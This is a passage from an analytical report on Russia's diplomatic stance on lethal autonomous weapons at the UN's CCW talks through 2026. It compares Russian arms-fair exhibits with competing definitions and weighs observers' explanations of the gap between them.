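Russia's last main argument is that only the CCW should deal with LAWS, because the GGE includes the states developing the technology and balances humanitarian concerns against defence interests. Britain and China also backed further work in the CCW in September 2026. But the CCW's consensus rule gives Russia a veto that it does not have in the General Assembly. In a 2021 paper, Russia opposed a binding instrument within the GGE and called it "counterproductive" to take the subject to any other forum, which together leave no forum for negotiating a treaty.

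### Votes, procedure and the report of September 2026

In March 2022, within weeks of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia held up the GGE's agenda, so delegates had to meet informally. It then voted against the General Assembly's resolutions on LAWS in 2023 and 2024, both of which passed. Explaining the second vote, the Russian Federation (2024) accused the sponsors of trying to open a parallel track in New York that would undermine the GGE. It also objected to the draft's emphasis on risks, ethics and human rights, and to "artificial deadlines". In the separate votes on paragraphs of that draft, Russia voted against ten and abstained on the rest.

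Russia's objections carry more weight in Geneva. When the GGE's final session opened on 31 August 2026, Russia agreed to the rules of procedure conditionally. If any non-governmental organisation "politicised" the work or accused a member state, Russia would treat the agreement as void and the group would have to reconsider it, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The chair replied that he intended to keep the debate technical.

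He had circulated a revised rolling text in June and a draft report in July. The ICRC considered the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, although it no longer contained the restriction to objects that are military by nature. The version the GGE adopted by consensus on 4 September was weaker still. A few days later, Austria told the preparatory meeting, without naming anyone, that "a few delegations" had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) blames those two countries. He writes for the advocacy group Lex International and favours a treaty.

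The chair nevertheless called the report "a monumental result". It contained an agreed characterisation of LAWS, prohibitions and other rules drawn from IHL, and a requirement for human judgement and control. The news agency AFP described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty (*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, Citizen Digital, 2026).

Russia welcomed the report and hoped that the Review Conference would endorse it. Its delegate said "our position remains unchanged" on regulation. He saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said the GGE should remain a forum for discussions. Russia had accepted a common description of LAWS, but in a non-binding document.

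### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and supporters of a treaty wanted it to turn the GGE's report into a negotiating mandate. In October, 50 states, including France, Germany, Italy and Brazil, had called for a strict mandate. The group, led by Ireland, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by that year's annual meeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Most member states favoured negotiations, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, arguing that existing humanitarian law was enough, Reuters reported in The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

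On the first day Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Observers' participation was also the subject of its condition in August. Once the conference got to the mandate, the text weakened in stages, which Løvold describes:

- The main proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its key parts were in square brackets, the usual sign of disagreement, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
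- On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand.
- During the night this became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
- At about 2:00 on Saturday the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
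- By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Løvold's account of the closed meetings is partly hearsay, and he is not neutral. But according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), the Guardian also attributed the failure to Russian objections after an all-night session. Stanciuc likewise reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. Russia's responsibility for the final change is therefore better established than the exact sequence of drafts.

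The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. This mandate leaves the instrument's legal status open, whereas a mandate to negotiate a protocol would have committed them to work on a binding text. Any member can still block the result. The mandate goes slightly further than the 2023 one, which asked only for "elements" of an instrument. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, thought that states had merely put off the problem for two more years.

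The United States shares responsibility for the weaker text. It largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with IHL, and Løvold describes both the United States and Russia gradually weakening the draft during the week. The majority made its concessions on Friday night to win over both countries. In Løvold's account of the last hours, however, only Russia refused the two o'clock text. Russia's objection was enough to remove the word "negotiate", so it is unclear whether the United States would have accepted it.

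## How the exhibits compare with the diplomacy, and how observers judged the gap

Whether Russia showed lethal autonomous weapons at its arms fair depends largely on the definition. If Kalashnikov's combat module worked as advertised, it would count as one under the rolling text of December 2025. It is unclear whether the module would meet the definition Russia proposed in 2019, which would exclude any loitering munition. Russian diplomats could therefore deny that such weapons exist without contradicting most of what exhibitors claimed.

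Observers have explained Russia's position in several ways. The explanation that best fits the record is that Russia, like other military powers, wants to keep its freedom to decide which weapons are acceptable.

### The exhibits under each definition

| Exhibit | Defence Ministry definition quoted in 2018 | Russia's 2019 proposal | Rolling text, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalashnikov's module on the Soratnik, as advertised in 2018 | Counts | Unclear: depends on what "involvement" means | Counts, unless a guard must approve each target |
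| Lancet loitering munition | Does not count: it is a munition | Does not count: it is ordnance and a drone | Counts as advertised in 2019, but not as Ukrainian intelligence described it in 2026 |
| Uran-9 ground vehicle, remotely operated | Counts | Does not count: soldiers drive it and fire | Does not count |

The Defence Ministry's definition includes remote control, so both modes of the Kalashnikov module meet it if the vehicle carrying the module is unmanned, as the Soratnik is. Under the rolling text, classification depends on whether a person or the weapon identifies, selects and engages the target. In the module's second mode, software was supposed to do all three. The module would fall outside the category if a guard had to approve each target, but it is unclear from Kalashnikov's description whether this was required.

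Russia's 2019 proposal is harder to apply. The module probably falls under the proposal if an operator's "involvement" means approving shots, but not if switching on the second mode is also involvement. An outsider would need Russia to explain the term to settle this, along with the module's software settings and the guards' orders, neither of which is public.

Russian diplomats could also exclude the module by calling it an existing system if the army adopted it. In 2018 Russia wrote that existing military systems with a high degree of autonomy "should not be classified as LAWS", and in 2024 it still wanted no special category for existing highly automated systems. Neither paper gives a cut-off date, so a weapon might stop counting as a LAWS once somebody fielded it.

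The Lancet falls outside both Russian definitions of lethal autonomous weapons, whatever its software does. The ministry's list of exemptions does not mention munitions that find their own targets, so someone might argue that the ministry meant its definition to cover them, but the definition excludes all munitions. Russia's 2019 proposal excludes the Lancet on two grounds, as ordnance and as a drone.

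The UN's disarmament office, by contrast, describes loitering munitions as an example of weapons with autonomous functions. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024), a chapter from the Russian research organisation PIR Center, reprints the office's description, which says that either an operator or "automated sensors onboard" may locate the target. Which of the two locates the target determines how the Lancet is classified under the rolling text.

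The Molniya that exploded in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 apparently had no link to an operator at the time, but the 2019 proposal would still exclude it because it was a drone. Whether the rolling text would cover it is debatable, because an operator apparently chose the petrol station and left the software to pick a point within it.

The Uran-9 meets both the ministry's 2018 definition and its separate definition of a "semi-autonomous weapon system", which is robotic equipment that requires an operator's involvement. Because these definitions overlap, the ministry's terms are a poor guide to what a treaty should cover. The vehicle fails the other two tests because soldiers aimed and fired its weapons in Syria. Its reported "limited ability" to engage enemies without manual direction could change the result under the rolling text, but no public test shows that it works.

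Another ground vehicle, the Nerekhta, comes closer to contradicting the diplomats' statements. Boulanin and colleagues, in SIPRI's *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), list it as deployed and able to "select and eliminate targets in a fully automated mode". Their source is a 2016 report by the state news agency RIA Novosti about an exercise near Irkutsk in which the robot guarded Topol-M nuclear missiles. If the description is accurate, the Nerekhta, which is neither a munition nor a drone, may have met Russia's own 2019 definition in 2016, a year before Russia told the GGE that no working samples existed. But this rests on one news report, and Boulanin and colleagues warn that the maturity of Russian military AI is hard to assess from public information.

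### Scharre and Bendett on the mismatch

Few observers judged the forum itself. Those who did mostly questioned whether the machines were what exhibitors claimed, like the journalists who recognised a Chinese toy under the robot dog's cover. The best-known comment on the gap between Russian marketing and diplomacy was about Russian arms companies in general.

Defense One's *Russia to the United Nations*, published shortly after the GGE's first session in November 2017, quoted Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He found it "a bit incongruous" that Russia did not want to discuss weapons that supposedly did not exist while its own companies claimed to be developing them. He also cited Russian commanders who had announced plans to build such weapons, and he wanted Russia to clarify its intentions, as the United States had done in a detailed policy.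 Others at the session pointed to Kalashnikov, which was already marketing weapons with autonomous targeting and firing.

"Incongruous" is a fair word. "Contradictory" would be too strong, because a company can be developing a weapon that does not exist yet. Scharre's point was about the government's reason for not discussing such weapons. It holds even if every company exaggerated, because a state whose manufacturers are trying to build a weapon has good reason to discuss it before they succeed.

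Samuel Bendett, who studied Russian military robotics at the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, thought Russia's position was more nuanced. He told Defense One that Russians were unsure how AI-driven robots would work in battle. He was not surprised that Russia resisted an international body that wanted to regulate its weapons, because the country stresses national sovereignty in many forums.

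Bendett thought Russia was interested in military autonomy. He noted that the Defence Ministry had begun a robotics programme in 2014 and had at least ten research centres studying autonomy in warfare. But an army can invest heavily in a technology without knowing how well it will work, and five months later the Uran-9's results in Syria showed that Russian engineers had plenty to be unsure about. Uncertainty explains Russia's later statements less well, because by 2024 its diplomats were calling it common knowledge that LAWS could outperform human operators.

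The mismatch was clearest in the summer of 2018, when an unnamed Foreign Ministry official told Kommersant that the technology "doesn't have operational models yet", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Opposes Killer Robot Ban, Media Reports*. At Army-2018, Kalashnikov was showing the station whose software supposedly "makes a decision about opening fire". The official may still have been right, because a prototype in a company video is not an operational model.

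### Possible reasons for the Russian position

The gap exists partly because exhibitors exaggerated. Kalashnikov oversold the Lancet, and the Uran-9's control range was far shorter than advertised. If most such claims were inflated, the diplomats may have had a more accurate view of what existed than the exhibitors presented.

But officials also made inflated or vague claims. At the roll-out of an upgraded Tu-22M3M bomber in 2018, Lieutenant General Sergei Kobylash, commander of Russia's long-range aviation, said, "This plane has artificial intelligence". SIPRI found too little information to establish whether it did, or for what purpose. Exaggeration also does not explain why Russia wanted to exempt munitions and drones from the definition of autonomous weapons, since a government confident that no such weapons existed would have had little need to exclude whole types.

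This explanation has also weakened over time. *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024), published by Scharre's think tank, CNAS, found that it was often difficult to tell whether the Defence Ministry had really used AI-enabled weapons, even in Ukraine. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) described Russia as moving incrementally towards autonomous decision-making, particularly at the front. Both judgements are about Russian weapons in general, and neither makes the forum's older advertisements more accurate.

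Industry lobbying is another possible reason for Russia's opposition to a ban. *Developing Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (Markotkin and Chernenko, Carnegie Endowment, 2020) traces that opposition to "efforts to lobby the interests of the domestic defense industry", but devotes only one sentence to the idea and gives no evidence for it. The paper does give an example of lobbying over driverless cars. In March 2020 an association that included the technology company Yandex wrote to three ministries to ask for the suspension of parts of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. The paper cites no such letter from an arms manufacturer about LAWS.

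Their explanation is still plausible. Rostec had acknowledged that Kalashnikov and three other subsidiaries were working on weapons with AI, and Russia's representatives in the GGE included officials from the defence and economic development ministries as well as diplomats. But because the state owns Rostec, the company's interests and the government's overlap so much that manufacturers may not have needed to lobby.

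Boulanin and colleagues thought that Russia, "like other nuclear-armed states", wanted as much freedom as possible to decide what counts as responsible use of military AI. They thought this because Russia has, and is developing, strategic weapons that operate without direct and continuous human supervision once activated, such as the Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone. A treaty that required constant supervision could affect these weapons.

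Some observers also thought that Russia valued its 2018 definition because it separated "good" weapons from "bad" ones. The Russian paper warns against such a division, but in practice it protects existing automated systems on the ground that they comply with international humanitarian law, so the criticism is partly justified.

Russia's wish to keep its freedom of action explains more of its record than sales talk or lobbying does. It fits the exemptions for munitions and drones, the insistence that each state choose its own methods of human control, and Russia's decisions in 2026 to accept a non-binding report in September and refuse to "negotiate" in November. But this explanation comes close to restating the behaviour, since any state that rejects limits keeps its freedom of action, and it does not explain why Russia values that freedom more than limits on its rivals.

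Anna Nadibaidze examined this problem in an article on Russia's identity as a great power. She read Russia's written submissions to CCW meetings from 2014 to March 2022, listened to recordings of its statements, and interpreted them in light of how Russian leaders describe their country's place in the world. Her analysis returns to two ideas, that the world has several centres of power and that the other great powers must treat Russia as an equal. She connects these ideas with Russia's complaints about "politicisation", its insistence on national standards of human control, and its attachment to the consensus rule. She does not claim that identity caused the position in any simple way, and accepts that strategic interests also matter.

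She objects to explanations based only on strategic interest because Russia opposes a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons even though it lags behind the United States and China in AI. A state that knows it is behind might be expected to want a treaty that restrains its competitors.

The objection is good but not decisive. Markotkin and Chernenko argue that Russia calls limits premature partly because it sees itself as a leader in AI and robotics. They think Russia is mistaken about this, and count 168 Russian AI start-ups against 6,903 in the United States. But a government that believes it is ahead has a strategic reason to refuse limits, even if it is wrong. A state that knows it is behind may also refuse them if it expects its rivals to cheat or fears that a treaty would make its disadvantage permanent.

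Identity is more useful for explaining Russia's quarrels over procedure. When its delegates delayed the GGE in March 2022, they complained that European Union restrictions discriminated against them, and in 2026 they argued over observers' rights. Winning such disputes does not advance a weapons programme, though the delays also suit a state that does not want a treaty.

### The Russian defence and the war in Ukraine

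Russian authors who defend their country's position see no gap between it and the exhibits. Elena Panina, director of the Russian institute RUSSTRAT, wrote in *Moscow is not on the side of killer robots* (2021) that LAWS "simply do not exist in the world". She called two commonly cited counterexamples "quasi-autonomous": a Turkish Kargu-2 drone that, according to a UN report, attacked retreating fighters in Libya in 2020 without contact with its operator, and a swarm of Israeli drones that AI allegedly controlled in 2021. She did not say what a drone would have to do to be fully autonomous, so her claim cannot be disproved.

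She argued more convincingly that, with vague definitions, a ban might cover a mine-clearing robot that could accidentally blow somebody up, or fail to cover a civilian vehicle packed with explosives. These are real drafting problems, and the rolling text's functional description deals with some of them, but Russia has resisted that approach.

The PIR Center chapter makes a more legal case, arguing that states should adopt new restrictions on a weapon only with clear evidence that its use can never comply with IHL. It also holds that only people can be expected to follow the principles of humanity, so the law should judge the officer who gives the order. This view of responsibility is coherent, but the chapter's test for new restrictions is very hard to meet, because almost any weapon has some lawful use, such as against a warship far out at sea.

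The chapter also concedes that the vast majority of states have no procedure for the Article 36 reviews on which Russia relies, yet it considers a mandatory common procedure redundant.

In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, argued that Russia's conduct in Ukraine undermines its claim that such weapons would improve compliance with IHL. Civilian casualties from short-range drones rose by 120% in 2025, to 577 killed and 3,288 injured. His strongest example is the drone that trails a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block. Its pilot can see the target and call off the attack until the last moment, the kind of timely intervention that Russia recommends in Geneva. According to Mako, Russian pilots have deliberately hunted civilians with these drones.

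This is weak evidence about autonomous weapons, because people were flying the drones, and Mako accepts that human commanders still made the final decisions. A Russian diplomat could reply that the humans were at fault. Mako's argument is stronger against Russia's other claim, that existing law and national discretion are enough. Both depend on a state's willingness to obey the law, and better sensors do not help if a pilot means to hit a civilian. The Molniya attack, three months after Mako wrote, comes closer to testing autonomy itself, but it is only one case and does not show how often human pilots make similar mistakes.

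### Other states that oppose a treaty

Panina complained that journalists singled Russia out when the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Israel, South Korea and Japan also opposed a complete ban, only more quietly. Her complaint was reasonable in 2021, but her list is now out of date. By 2024 the PIR Center chapter counted France and Germany among the states that wanted negotiations, but did not consider them supporters of a radical ban. In October 2026 both countries joined the call for a strict mandate.

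Russia is also not alone in denying that autonomous weapons exist. British officials have held that no existing weapon meets their criteria for autonomy, according to Seminar's *Playing the long game on autonomous weapons*. At the GGE's 2017 session, Israel considered such weapons too difficult to define at the time, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* recorded. The Danish Institute for International Studies' *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them* attributes the variety of definitions at that session partly to states' different technological capabilities and strategic interests. Markotkin and Chernenko illustrate the confusion when they report Russia's view that LAWS do not exist, then write that the United States, Israel and the United Kingdom have "successful LAWS projects" and hold similar positions.

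Russia's definition stands out for excluding weapons by type, so a drone's software doesn't affect whether it is covered. India, Japan and Singapore also wanted wording that might keep some guided missiles out, but their version still classified weapons by what they do.

The United States has relied less than Russia on the claim that the weapons do not exist. Since 2014 its delegates have argued that autonomy is acceptable as long as people exercise "appropriate levels" of judgement, SIPRI reports, and that existing law is sufficient. Like Russia, they have also argued that AI could make attacks more precise and so spare civilians. An American company that advertised an autonomous weapon would therefore embarrass US diplomats less than Kalashnikov embarrassed Russia's. But both governments want to keep building such weapons without new legal limits.

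When Nadibaidze wrote in 2022, Russia was becoming isolated, since the United States and several other developers of military AI were at least willing to discuss a code of conduct or a guide to good practice. The American position has since moved closer to Russia's. In November 2025 a General Assembly committee approved a resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi opposed (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The United States had voted for a similar text a year earlier, but this time it objected to "a global governance regime" for a critical technology, an argument close to the defence of sovereignty that Bendett and Nadibaidze had found in Russia's statements.

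Russia, the United States and Israel again took the same side at the November 2026 Review Conference. Advocacy groups blamed Russia most for the obstruction, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News, which added that the United States, too, wanted fewer limits on developing AI weapons.
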